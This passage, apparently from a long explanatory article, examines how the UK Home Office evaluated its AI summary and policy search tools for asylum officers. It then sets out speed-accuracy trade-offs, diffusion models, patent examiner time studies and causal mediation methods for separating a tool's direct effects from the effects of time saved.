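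Critics often repeat the evaluation's statement that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 officers answered the survey the ministry used, so if the figure comes from that survey, it represents six people.

### The summaries that never reached an officer

Technical specialists read every summary before an officer could use it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and officers decided those cases in the usual way. This protected applicants, but it limits the pilot's findings in several ways.

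The quality result applies only to summaries that specialists had already screened. The pilot could not show whether faulty summaries would mislead officers, because officers never saw the ones that specialists had identified as faulty. The 23 minutes also do not include the time specialists spent screening. If checking a summary took a specialist as much time as the summary saved an officer, the ministry saved no time overall.

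Removing cases can also change the mix, as in Office D. Perhaps the tool failed more often on long or confused interviews. Suppose the removed 9% would have taken twice as long to review as the others. With a comparison-group average of 72 minutes, an ordinary transcript would take about 66 minutes and a difficult one 132. If the ministry left the difficult transcripts out of the test group's average but kept similar ones in the comparison group's, the test group's average would be 6 minutes lower even if the tool saved no time. That is a quarter of the reported saving. The evaluation does not describe which cases the specialists removed, so the actual effect of removing them could be larger or close to zero.

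### Which office the pilots could be

Quality did not visibly change in the pilots but rose by 2 points in the invented office, so we can compare only their patterns, not the exact numbers. The figures do not rule out any of the three routes.

- Office A's pattern fits if helpful suggestions and lost reading time cancelled out. A gain of 6 points from the summaries and a loss of 6 from the shorter review would leave quality unchanged.
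- Office B's pattern fits if the minutes were not needed and the tools' content made no difference either way.
- Office D's pattern fits the summary pilot, for which the ministry did not report whether the two groups had similar cases. It is less likely in the policy search pilot, because the two groups had similar mixes of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum. Two claims from the same country on the same ground can still differ greatly in difficulty, for instance if one applicant's account is consistent and the other's is not.

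An easier mix of claims could even hide harm. If the tool in Office D reduced accuracy on hard claims from 50% to 40%, officers would get 43.2 easy and 4.8 hard claims right out of 60. Average accuracy would be exactly 80%, the same as without the tool, although people with hard claims would fare worse.

The ministry also interviewed officers, and none who had used the summaries felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. If they are right, the suggestion route had no effect and the pilot looks more like Office B. But officers cannot easily know what they would have decided without a summary, and an officer who skipped a passage doesn't know what it contained. The ministry also interviewed only 11 people after the second phase of the summary pilot.

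### The dispute over the tools

The government's case rests on the time savings and on the officer's continuing responsibility. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Home Office minister Norris (2026) said that officers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Quality reviewers also check whether officers have considered every document. In an earlier answer, Norris said that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had agreed to the methods used in the pilots.

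The 23-minute saving is harder to interpret because officers are required to read the whole transcript. If they still do, the summary may be replacing a second reading, when an officer returns to a case and needs to remember it. Pilot users did describe the summary as a refresher. If officers were instead skipping parts of the first reading, they would be breaking the rule, and the saving would come from the lost attention that worries critics. The pilot's time logs don't show which happened.

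Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues that checking the output may add to officers' work and that mistakes may reappear as appeals. It also notes that nobody outside the ministry knows how the 9% of faulty summaries were distributed by nationality, language or complexity. Some officers in the pilot partly supported the point about checking, saying they saved little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple.

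Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that a human signature on the decision does not fix a summary that left something out. Like the barristers, they also object that officers need not check the output against the source. This is compatible with the minister's answer, because officers can be required to read the transcript without being required to compare the summary with it. Legal scholar Johari (2026) adds that the summary does not mark where it departs from the applicant's account. Officers would then have to find the discrepancies unaided, and a thorough search could take up the time saved.

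The critics' strongest new evidence concerns the summaries in live use. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 45 of them failed. That is 22%, more than twice the pilot's 9%. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 30 of the 56 summaries specialists examined at a second stage also failed, but adds that the exact test for a failure is unclear. These figures don't prove that the tool got worse, because the ministry may have applied a stricter standard than in the pilot or picked summaries that looked doubtful. They do make it hard to treat 9% as the error rate in everyday use.

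The campaigners also estimate that those 203 summaries are about 0.3% of some 70,000 cases processed in the period. The 70,000 looks high, given that 115,872 people received an initial decision in the whole year to June 2026, but even if there were only 35,000 cases, specialists would have checked fewer than 1% of summaries.

Their argument that the tools have failed to speed up the system is weaker. By their analysis, monthly initial decisions after April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time between interview and decision was 29% longer. But the backlog had more than halved in a year, so officers had fewer claims to decide. The average wait can also rise because officers are deciding old cases, which is another change in the mix of cases. These totals cannot show what would have happened without the tools.

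A defence of the policy search tool based on national quality scores would have the same problem. The satisfactory share of asylum decisions rose from 51% in the year to March 2025 to 54% in the year to October 2025, and the ministry finished introducing the tool in July 2025. But it also raised officers' productivity targets that month, and it had begun a quality improvement plan in March. Of the 252 officers who answered the inspectors' survey that summer, only 38% had used the tool, while 15% had used other AI tools. Inspectors also found that staff had used general chatbots inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, so a group of officers without the official tools may still be using AI.

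### The tools in October 2026

Both tools are now in general use. The ministry opened the policy search tool to all asylum officers in July 2025 and introduced the interview summaries on 27 April 2026. In March 2026 it was also developing a tool to help write letters, according to Norris.

The safeguard that shaped the summary pilot appears to have been dropped. When an MP asked how the ministry would keep faulty summaries away from officers, Norris cited the duty to read all the evidence, regular quality checks and a feedback inbox, but did not mention any check before use. He also said in April that specialists were still testing the policy search tool. By August, his colleague Anna Turley had confirmed that the testing had ended, according to the Electronic Immigration Network.

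In *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published on 12 October, the Open Rights Group called on the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent evaluation of their accuracy in live use. The borders inspector has since asked the group for more information while choosing next year's inspection topics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The inspector would not confirm which topics are being considered. The Home Office says it regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations of their introduction.

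## The trade-off between speed and accuracy

In the invented benefits office example, the tool cut handling time from 60 minutes to 40. The faster pace lowered Office A's accuracy by 6 points and did not affect Office B's. People who decide faster usually make more mistakes, a pattern psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes the same pattern in insects, rodents and primates.

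A speed-accuracy curve shows the share of decisions that are correct at each handling time, for the same officers and the same kind of case. It usually climbs steeply and then flattens, because officers tend to learn less from a second hour with a file than from the first. Between 40 and 60 minutes, Office A's curve is still climbing, while Office B's is flat.

Officers who read less of each file move down their speed-accuracy curve, saving time but getting more cases wrong. A tool that finds the right rule in seconds shifts the curve upwards, because officers learn more per minute and decide more accurately at any given pace. The tool can do this by making suggestions or by directing officers' attention. In Office A, the tool shifted the curve upwards, but officers also moved down it.

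### The diffusion model

Psychologists use the diffusion model to describe quick choices between two options. For an officer who must grant or refuse a claim, the model treats the evidence as a running total that starts at zero. Each moment of reading adds a little evidence, which on average favours the right answer but also contains random noise. The officer decides when the total reaches one of two boundaries, and the decision is right if it reaches +a first and wrong if it reaches −a first.

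The rate v is the amount of evidence for the right answer that the officer gains per unit of time, so a tool that gives better information raises v. The boundary a is the amount of evidence the officer demands before deciding, which is the model's measure of care. With the noise set to 1, two formulas follow:

share correct = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. The units of time are arbitrary.

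| | Rate v | Boundary a | Decisions right | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.5 | 1.5 | 81.8% | 1.91 |
| Tool, same care | 0.8 | 1.5 | 91.7% | 1.56 |
| Tool, less care | 0.8 | 1.0 | 83.2% | 0.83 |
| No tool, less care | 0.5 | 1.0 | 73.1% | 0.92 |

Suppose a trial compares officers who lack the tool with officers who have it and have become less careful. It finds that accuracy rose by 1.4 points and time fell by more than half. The small gain in accuracy combines a rise of 9.9 points from better information with a fall of 8.5 points from reduced care. As in Office A, withdrawing the tool without restoring the officers' earlier care would lower accuracy, here to 73.1%.

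Officers using the tool can be just as careful in less time. If the evidence threshold a stays at 1.5, they reach it sooner, and mean time falls from 1.91 to 1.56. If they instead spent the full 1.91, they would in effect be demanding more evidence (a = 1.73) and would get 94.1% of decisions right.

Time pressure mostly lowers a. In the 2025 experiment *Optimizing the Color Shapes Task for Ambulatory Assessment and Drift Diffusion Modeling*, researchers cut the time allowed for an answer from 10 seconds to 3, and the estimated boundary fell as expected in one version of the task. But *The samplr package* summarises analyses in which hurrying also changed v, though to a smaller extent. A hurried officer may therefore both stop sooner and read less well, in which case the less-care rows of the table understate the damage.

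### A suggestion as a head start

An officer who sees a recommendation before opening the file may start out leaning towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and the model can represent it by starting the running total at z instead of zero. A right suggestion makes z positive and a wrong one makes it negative:

share correct = (1 − exp(−2v(a + z))) / (1 − exp(−4av))

If a suggestion moves the starting point by 0.5 for the officer without better information (v = 0.5, a = 1.5), the officer decides correctly 91.0% of the time when the suggestion is right, in a mean time of 1.46. When the suggestion is wrong, accuracy falls to 66.5% and the mean time rises to 1.99.

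Overall accuracy then depends on how often the suggestion is right. If it is right 90% of the time, the officer gets 88.5% of cases right, compared with 82% alone. The officer's accuracy stays at 82% even if the suggestion is right only about 62% of the time, because the officer still weighs the file and uses the suggestion as one more piece of evidence. At this break-even point, mean time falls from 1.91 to 1.66. This calculation assumes that the tool's mistakes are spread evenly over easy and confusing files. If the tool errs mainly on files that also confuse officers, the break-even point is higher.

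Anchoring may do more than shift the starting point of a decision. In a perception experiment, *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation* found that a model in which bias pushed the accumulating evidence toward one option fitted people's choices better than a model in which bias only moved the starting point. An officer who has read a recommendation to refuse might likewise interpret each ambiguous sentence as a reason to refuse.

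The right remedy depends on how a wrong suggestion affects the officer. Suppose the office tells officers to take more care, and a, the amount of evidence they require before deciding, rises from 1.5 to 2.5. If the suggestion only moved the starting point, the loss of accuracy shrinks from 15 percentage points to 5. If it instead distorted how the officer read the file, cutting v, the rate at which evidence builds towards the correct decision, from 0.5 to 0.2, the loss grows from 17 points to 19. Extra time therefore helps much less in the second case.

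### What two averages can recover

The two formulas also work backwards. With P for the share correct, T for the mean time and L for ln(P/(1 − P)):

a² = LT / (2(2P − 1)) and v² = L(2P − 1) / (2T)

Psychologists have a similar simplified model, EZ-diffusion, which *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) describes as easier to estimate than the full diffusion model.

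For the invented office, with time measured in hours, 80% accuracy at 60 minutes without the tool gives v = 0.64 and a = 1.07, while 82% at 40 minutes with it gives v = 0.85 and a = 0.89. Under this model, the tool raised the information gained per hour by 32%, and officers became 17% less careful. The model also predicts that officers would be 75% accurate without the tool if they had 40 minutes, and 87% accurate with it if they took the full hour. Office A's figures were 74% and 88%.

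The model would give the same answer for Offices A, B and D, because all three have the same averages, so its answer is not evidence that the office is Office A. It cannot describe Office B, where the extra 20 minutes make no difference, because in the model more time always improves accuracy if v is above zero. Experiments that set time limits on people using AI can test this assumption.

The answer also depends on how officers spend the hour. Psychologists call time spent on anything other than deciding "non-decision time". In a laboratory it is a fraction of a second, but in an office it includes typing and filling in forms. Suppose 25 of the original 60 minutes were clerical and the tool removed 20 of them. Officers would then spend 35 minutes deciding, with or without the tool. The same averages would imply that v rose by 8% and care by 1%, and the apparent loss of care would be explained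 by the time saved on clerical work.

*Mechanisms of Training-Related Change in Processing Speed* explains that researchers normally fit the full model to the errors and the whole distribution of response times. This provides much more information than two averages. An office could do the same with its own logs, but casework that takes hours also fits the model's other assumptions poorly.

In the simple model, right and wrong decisions take equally long on average. People's response times often differ between the two, so the full model lets the rate and the starting point vary from one trial to the next. Officers probably depart from the simple model even further, because they spend longer on difficult files and also get more of them wrong. If so, using a single v for every case would be wrong. An office could easily check this by comparing the time spent on decisions that reviewers later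 marked right with the time spent on those they marked wrong.

Evidence also arrives unevenly in casework. An officer may learn almost nothing for three weeks and then receive an employer's letter that settles the claim, so the steady rate v is at best an average of rates that vary widely from hour to hour.

### Models fitted to choices made with AI

Researchers have begun to fit these models to the decisions of people who receive advice from AI, mostly on short laboratory tasks. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, ran two online experiments with 46 participants each. In under half an hour, each participant agreed or disagreed 392 times with advice on whether an X-ray showed a broken bone. The researchers attributed the advice either to an AI or to people, who were other participants in one experiment and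 trained radiologists in the other.

Participants took longer over the AI's advice, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. The researchers fitted a related model in which evidence for agreeing and evidence for disagreeing build up separately until one reaches a threshold. They attributed the delay to a higher threshold, meaning more care, and found no clear difference in how fast evidence built up. The result was fairly weak. For accepting correct advice, the estimated probability that the threshold was higher for AI was 99% in the first experiment and 82% in the second (50% would mean no difference).

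Participants also leaned towards agreeing before they had weighed the X-ray, whoever gave the advice. This tendency was 5 to 30 times as large as the extra caution about AI, and it was reasonable because the advice was right in 60 to 67% of cases. But nobody judged X-rays without advice, so the experiments cannot show whether an AI recommendation makes people more or less careful than they would be alone. The participants were not radiologists and spent less than four seconds on each judgement.

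*A race to belief* (2025) fits a diffusion model to university students' choices between AI and human informants. In its model, a preference for AI could come from faster evidence accumulation, a shifted starting point or a lower decision boundary. Counting choices is not enough to tell these apart.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead leaves time out and uses signal detection theory, which separates a person's general readiness to accept advice from their ability to tell good advice from bad. Suppose an officer alone is right 80% of the time and the tool 90%, with independent mistakes. When they disagree, the officer accepts 60% of the correct suggestions and 30% of the wrong ones, and the final decisions are right 88.4% of the time. If the officer becomes readier to accept any suggestion, and those rates rise to 80% and 50%, accuracy reaches 90.4%, because the tool is right more often than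 the officer. The model cannot show whether the officer accepted more suggestions because they had less time to check them.

### Less time at the patent office

The US patent office gives examiners fewer hours per application when it promotes them, which provides unusually good evidence of how time alone affects decisions. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.2 million applications decided up to 2012. The examiners had to judge whether an invention was new and not obvious, without AI assistance of the kind described here, and spent an average of 19 hours on each application.

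The table shows the hours allowed at each pay grade in two technical fields, and the rise in the share of applications granted across all fields. The researchers compared each examiner with the same person at a lower grade, so differences between generous and strict examiners cannot explain the rise. Supervisors also generally assign applications at random within a technical unit.

| Pay grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (points) | Rise after allowing for years of experience |
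|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

When patent examiners' allowed time roughly halves, the grant rate rises by 10 to 19 percentage points, against an overall rate of 68%. Frakes and Wasserman also found that promoted examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare.

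The researchers tested whether senior examiners granted more patents because they had become better at recognising good applications. They looked at inventions whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application. After an examiner was promoted, the applications they granted were less likely to succeed at those offices. This suggests that at least some of the extra grants were mistakes.

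The simple diffusion model can be wrong about which mistakes haste will cause. When the running total starts midway between the boundaries, lowering a increases both wrongful grants and wrongful refusals. But American law presumes that a patent application is valid, so an examiner who cannot state a reason for rejection must grant the patent. If an examiner has a 50% chance of finding the document that defeats a bad application in the first 10 hours of searching, and the same chance in the next 10 if the first search fails, then 50% of bad applications are granted after 10 hours and 25% after 20. Good applications are granted either way. In a benefits office where the claimant has to prove the case, a hurried officer might instead refuse too often.

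Promotions change more than the hours examiners get per application. Experience doesn't explain why grant rates rise after promotion, because examiners who stay at one grade eventually grant less. By the ninth year at GS-14, their grant rate is more than 5 percentage points below its level on arrival. Higher pay doesn't explain the rise either, because raises within a grade bring no such jump. Senior examiners gain the right to sign decisions without review, but grant rates also rise after promotions at lower grades, which don't bring that right.

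Some doubts remain because the office does not promote examiners at random, and the estimates rely most on those who stay at a grade for some time. The table also lists the hours allowed, which may differ from the hours worked. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that the two researchers later argued that doubling examination time would cut the overall grant rate by 19 points. Doubling would give GS-14 examiners roughly the hours allowed at GS-7, but it would give a GS-7 in artificial intelligence about 90 hours, far beyond anything in the data.

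### The British backlog drive

The British asylum system also sped up, in circumstances that are much harder to interpret. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had pledged to process more than 90,000 old claims by the end of 2023. The Home Office made around 50,000 initial decisions in the last three months of that year, about five times as many as a year earlier, according to *The asylum backlog* by the British think tank IPPR.

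Over the same period, the share of sampled decisions that the Home Office's own reviewers judged satisfactory fell from 72% in 2022/23 to 52% in 2023/24, according to Asian Lite (2024). Inspectors under Tuckett calculated a lower figure for 2023/24, 45% of 998 decisions, but excluded some teams, such as those handling children's claims. The National Audit Office concluded in *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) that faster processing had sometimes lowered decision quality.

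A fall of 20 points fits the trade-off, but the ministry changed several other things at about the same time.

- The measure changed. The Home Office introduced a new scoring method in October 2022, according to the newsletter post *A quick one from me on the stats*. That was halfway through the year with the 72% score, so the two figures may not be comparable.
- The officers changed. The ministry recruited more than 800 between January and September 2023 without testing them for the skills the job requires, and it compressed their training. Inexperienced officers may learn less from each hour with a file, which is a fall in v.
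- The cases changed. Officers could grant some well-founded claims without a full interview, which should have made the average case easier and quality higher.
- The law changed. EIN (2025) quotes the Home Office as saying that most decisions since the start of 2024 have fallen under a higher standard of proof. This overlaps only with the last months of 2023/24.

The inspectors' tables also show that 7% of decisions were unsatisfactory with the wrong outcome in both 2023/24 and 2024/25. Most of the faults reviewers recorded were therefore in the evidence or the reasoning. The tables begin in April 2023, so they cannot show whether wrong outcomes were rarer before the drive.

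In 2023 the Home Office told officers to finish the main asylum interview in two hours. In the inspectors' survey, 195 of 252 officers disagreed that this was long enough to explore a claim fully. Case files showed officers asking applicants to keep their answers short, and an internal review of similar cases in autumn 2024 found that officers cited time pressure as the reason.

Officers spent some of the saved time on further interviews. Before the limit, 2.1% of interviews needed a further interview, compared with 17.7% between October 2024 and June 2025. The limit itself caused part of that increase, because an officer who runs out of time has to book a second session even if the first went well. But inspectors also found that, in February 2025, up to 75% of the interviews held to repair a substandard first one resulted from poor practice by the officer.

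The Home Office disputes part of this account. It told the inspectors that a more flexible model has allowed at least two and a half hours since November 2024, and up to three where necessary. It also said that the average interview in the six months to November 2025 lasted two hours and one minute. Neither the Home Office nor the inspectors published how long officers spent on whole cases before and during the drive. Those figures would be needed to place the two years on a speed-accuracy curve.

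## Direct and indirect effects

Even if an office logged the time spent on every case, it would not know how much of a tool's effect came from time. Statisticians call handling time a mediator, a variable that the tool changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Since the early 1990s, they have worked out how to divide a total effect into a part that passes through the mediator and a part that does not. An analyst can use their theory to define exactly how Offices A and B differ and to identify the assumptions needed to tell them apart.

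### Four effects

For a single claim, let M(1) be the handling time if the officer has the tool and M(0) the handling time without it. Y(t, m) still depends on the tool and the minutes, but now indicates whether the decision on that claim would be right. Averaging Y(t, m) over all claims gives the percentages in the tables for Offices A and B.

| Effect | Formula | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | The officer gets the tool, and handling time changes in response |
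| Natural indirect | Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0)) | Only the handling time, from what it would be without the tool to what it would be with it |
| Natural direct | Y(1, M(t)) − Y(0, M(t)) | Only the tool, while the claim keeps the handling time it would have under t |
| Controlled direct | Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) | Only the tool, while every claim gets the same m minutes |

The total effect is the sum of the natural indirect effect at one value of t and the natural direct effect at the other.

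The direct effect includes both the suggestion route and any change in which pages an officer reads. The definitions also assume that using the tool on one claim does not change the decision on another, so they exclude the freed-time route.

Natural and controlled effects differ when handling time varies from claim to claim. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001, Pearl (2013) imagines a drug that gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin. One patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. This patient's natural direct effect is zero, because it holds aspirin at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect at one aspirin a day is positive. Similarly, an officer could settle a claim in 10 minutes without the tool, while the tool raises a good point that takes another half hour to check.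 With handling time held at 10 minutes, the tool makes no difference, but with 40 minutes it corrects the decision.

A manager who plans to allot 40 minutes to every claim needs the controlled direct effect at 40 minutes. The natural direct effect suits a manager who wants to keep the tool but let officers spend as long on each claim as they would have without it. Pearl gives a similar example, in which a drug company hopes to eliminate the headaches its drug causes and wants to know whether the drug would still work. Indirect effects have no controlled version, because holding handling time fixed blocks the indirect path and leaves only the direct one.

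### Office C

Office C has the same observed averages as the other invented offices. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every claim takes 60 minutes without the tool and 40 with it.

| | 60 minutes | 40 minutes | Effect of losing 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 80 (observed) | 70 | −10 |
| With the tool | 82 | 82 (observed) | 0 |
| Effect of suggestions | +2 | +12 | |

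The total effect of 2 points can be split in two ways, depending on which change comes first. If an analyst first hurries the officers and then gives them the tool, the time effect is −10 and the suggestion effect is +12. If the analyst gives them the tool first and then hurries them, the suggestion effect is +2 and the time effect is 0. Both splits are correct. Statisticians label the effects "pure" or "total" to show which order they used, as *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) explains. An effect is pure if the other factor stays at its no-tool value, so the −10 is a pure indirect effect and the +12 is a total direct effect.

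The order matters because the tool and the time serve the same purpose. Perhaps officers used the last 20 minutes to search for the right provision, which the tool now finds at once. Losing those minutes would then harm only officers who still have to search.

A manager should therefore choose the split that matches the decision. Giving officers back the full hour would not improve accuracy, because the time effect with the tool is zero. Withdrawing the tool while keeping the faster pace would cut accuracy to 70%. Averaging the two splits would give −5 for time and +7 for suggestions, which are not the effects of either choice.

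### The decision nobody can observe

A randomised trial gives the total effect because the analyst observes Y(1, M(1)) for claims decided with the tool and Y(0, M(0)) for claims decided without it. To split that effect into direct and indirect effects, the analyst also needs either Y(0, M(1)), the decision an officer would make without the tool in the time the claim would have taken with it, or Y(1, M(0)), the decision an officer would make with the tool in the time the claim would have taken without it. The analyst observes neither for any claim in the trial.

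Pearl credits the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland with pointing out in 1992 that, to separate direct from indirect effects, researchers would have to test the same group twice, with and without the treatment. An officer who has decided a claim with the tool cannot decide it again as if for the first time. Parallel, crossover and encouragement designs also set or influence the handling time, but a trial that randomises only the tool has to rely on an assumption to separate the two effects.

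### Why adding handling time to a regression fails

The usual assumption is sequential ignorability. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) proved in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* that it is enough to recover the natural effects. The assumption requires that the choice of which claims get the tool is as good as random, which randomisation guarantees. It also requires that handling time is as good as random among claims with the same tool status and recorded characteristics, but randomising the tool does not ensure this.

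Under this assumption, an analyst can regress accuracy on the tool and on minutes together, and read the coefficient on the tool as the direct effect. Psychologists and other social scientists have done so for decades. In casework it can go badly wrong, because hard claims take longer and also go wrong more often. Office A's claims might look like this:

| | Share of claims | Minutes without tool | Right without tool | Minutes with tool | Right with tool |
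|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 40 | 90% | 20 | 92% |
| Hard | 25% | 120 | 50% | 100 | 52% |
| All | 100% | 60 | 80% | 40 | 82% |

Suppose that for both kinds of claim, spending 20 fewer minutes lowers accuracy by 6 points and the suggestions raise it by 8. An analyst who has no record of difficulty sees only that, in each arm, the claims that took 80 minutes longer were decided correctly 40 points less often, which gives a regression coefficient of −0.5 points per minute. The tool saved 20 minutes, so the analyst attributes a gain of 10 points to the time saved. The total gain was only 2 points, so the suggestions appear to have lowered accuracy by 8.

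Both signs are wrong. A manager who trusted the regression would remove the suggestions and push officers to work still faster.

Recording whether each claim is easy or hard would reduce the error, because the analyst could then compare claims of similar difficulty. But difficulty varies within each of those groups, and officers see things in a file that no database records. The Colorado child-protection teams also talked longest about the children who turned out to be at greatest risk.

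Some confounders arise only after the officer opens the tool. For example, an odd recommendation may make the officer doubtful, and that doubt may both lengthen the reading and change the ruling. Including a measure of doubt in the regression does not solve this, because sequential ignorability allows adjustment only for characteristics that existed before the tool was introduced.

Researchers studying AI still use this method. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, the treatment lowered quality scores on one task by 4.96 points, and the researchers attributed about a third of that drop to the treatment's effect on document length. They warn that this split depends on a strong assumption that may not hold, because a more capable worker might write both longer and better documents. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement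 Learning* (2026) also uses time spent as a mediator to explain an AI tutor's effect on exam results.

### Why randomising the minutes is not enough

If an office decided by lottery both who gets the tool and how long each claim takes, it could estimate the average of Y(t, m) for every combination of t and m, and so every controlled effect. It still could not estimate the natural effects, because they depend on which claims the tool speeds up and whether those are the claims that need the time.

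*Experimental Identification of Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2012) contains an example that carries over to an office with 100 claims, in which officers either read a file in full or skim it, and the tool's suggestions have no effect of their own.

| Claims | With the tool | Without the tool | Decision if read in full | Decision if skimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Read in full | Skimmed | Wrong | Right |
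| 30 | Skimmed | Skimmed | Right | Wrong |
| 10 | Skimmed | Read in full | Wrong | Right |
| 30 | Read in full | Read in full | Right | Wrong |

The tool raises the number of files read in full from 40 to 60 but reduces the number of right decisions by 20. It turns 30 right decisions into wrong ones and 10 wrong decisions into right ones. This happens even though reading every file in full would give 60 right decisions and skimming every file would give 40, because the files the tool gets officers to read in full are those where extra reading misleads them.

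Analysts rule out such cases by assuming cross-world independence, which means that the outcome a claim would have at a given handling time with the tool is unrelated to how long it would have taken without the tool, and vice versa. The two worlds are those with and without the tool, and only one of them can occur for any claim. Randomisation cannot guarantee this assumption, and no data can refute it (*Challenges in Statistics*, 2025). *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives a practical example in which the assumption fails even though nothing that happens after treatment confounds the mediator and the outcome.

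According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the standard formulas hold without cross-world independence if the effects are redefined. Each claim gets a time drawn at random from all the times in the other world, instead of the time it would have taken there. In the 100 claims above, the redefined effect is a gain of 4 points (a 20-point rise in full reading multiplied by a 20-point benefit), although the real claims suffered a loss of 20 points. The redefined effect describes an office that shuffles reading times among its claims, so a simple layoff claim might get the two hours meant for a disputed dismissal.

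### What a single trial can establish

Without any of these assumptions, a trial still limits what the indirect effect can be. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) gives the limits when the mediator and outcome each take two values, such as quick or slow and right or wrong. If researchers randomise only the tool, the range of possible indirect effects always includes zero, so the trial alone can never show whether the change in handling time helped or harmed.

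Suppose that each claim decided with the tool would have had the same outcome at any handling time. The indirect effect would then be zero, and no trial result could rule this out, because nobody saw those claims decided at another pace.

In the invented office, suppose 30 of every 100 claims are quick without the tool and 70 are quick with it. Officers using the tool get 60 of those 70 right, and 82 of all 100. Given these data, the number they would get right with the tool at the old pace could be anywhere from 0 to 100. The effect of the faster pace on officers with the tool could therefore be anywhere from −18 to +82 percentage points.

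The range is narrower if the tool changes the pace of few claims. If 3 claims in 100 are quick without the tool and 5 are quick with it, of which 4 are right, the limits are −4 and +7. The effect could still be positive or negative, but the office would know that the change of pace cannot matter much. More recent work, including *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025), provides limits for analysts who accept every assumption except cross-world independence.

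### Sensitivity analysis

An analyst can also ask how badly sequential ignorability would have to fail to change the conclusion. The 2010 method of Imai and colleagues uses two regressions, one that predicts minutes from the tool and one that predicts accuracy from the tool and minutes. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ (rho), the correlation between the parts the two regressions leave unexplained, is zero.

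In Office A, the hard claims take longer than the first regression predicts. They also go wrong more often than they would if difficulty did not matter. This makes ρ negative. The analyst cannot estimate ρ from the trial, but can recalculate the split for different values of it:

| Assumed ρ | Effect through time | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | −8 |
| −0.30 | +4 | −2 |
| −0.44 | 0 | +2 |
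| −0.62 | −6 | +8 |

The bottom row gives the true values in this example. The apparent benefit of hurrying disappears at ρ = −0.44. An unrecorded factor could produce that value if it explained 44% of the leftover variation in both time and accuracy. An analyst who knows that difficulty strongly affects both should not trust the +10.

Imai and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two newscasts about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the public-order version were 0.54 points less tolerant of the Klan on a seven-point scale. Under sequential ignorability, 0.51 of this came through greater concern for public order. The estimate would change sign only if ρ were below −0.68, but allowing for chance error, it could be zero if ρ were between −0.79 and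 −0.49.

The researchers worried most about confounding by political ideology. Conservative students tend to care more about public order and, in some cases, to be more sympathetic to the Klan, which would make ρ positive and leave the conclusion intact. But for the office, the most obvious confounder is difficulty, which pushes ρ in the direction that reverses the result.

The method covers only confounders that existed before the tool came in, so it does not address cases where an odd recommendation prompts an officer's doubts. Without some judgement about ρ, the linear model allows an indirect effect of any size. In their 2012 slides, Imai and colleagues say that "sensitivity analysis does not solve the problem".

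### The dispute over unobservable outcomes

When the Royal Statistical Society discussed the paper on experimental designs in March 2012, several statisticians doubted that researchers should estimate natural effects at all. Donald Rubin argued that an outcome such as Y(0, 40) is ill defined if it depends on how the 40 minutes come about. An officer whose supervisor stops them at 40 minutes may decide differently from one who finishes in that time. Fabrizia Mealli added that some combinations may never occur. For example, an officer who has been shown the right provision cannot spend 20 minutes searching for it.

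Vanessa Didelez called the interest in such quantities "a mystery to me" and asked what practical question they answer that simpler quantities do not. John Bullock and Donald Green advised researchers to measure the effect of the treatment and, separately, the average effect of changing the mediator.

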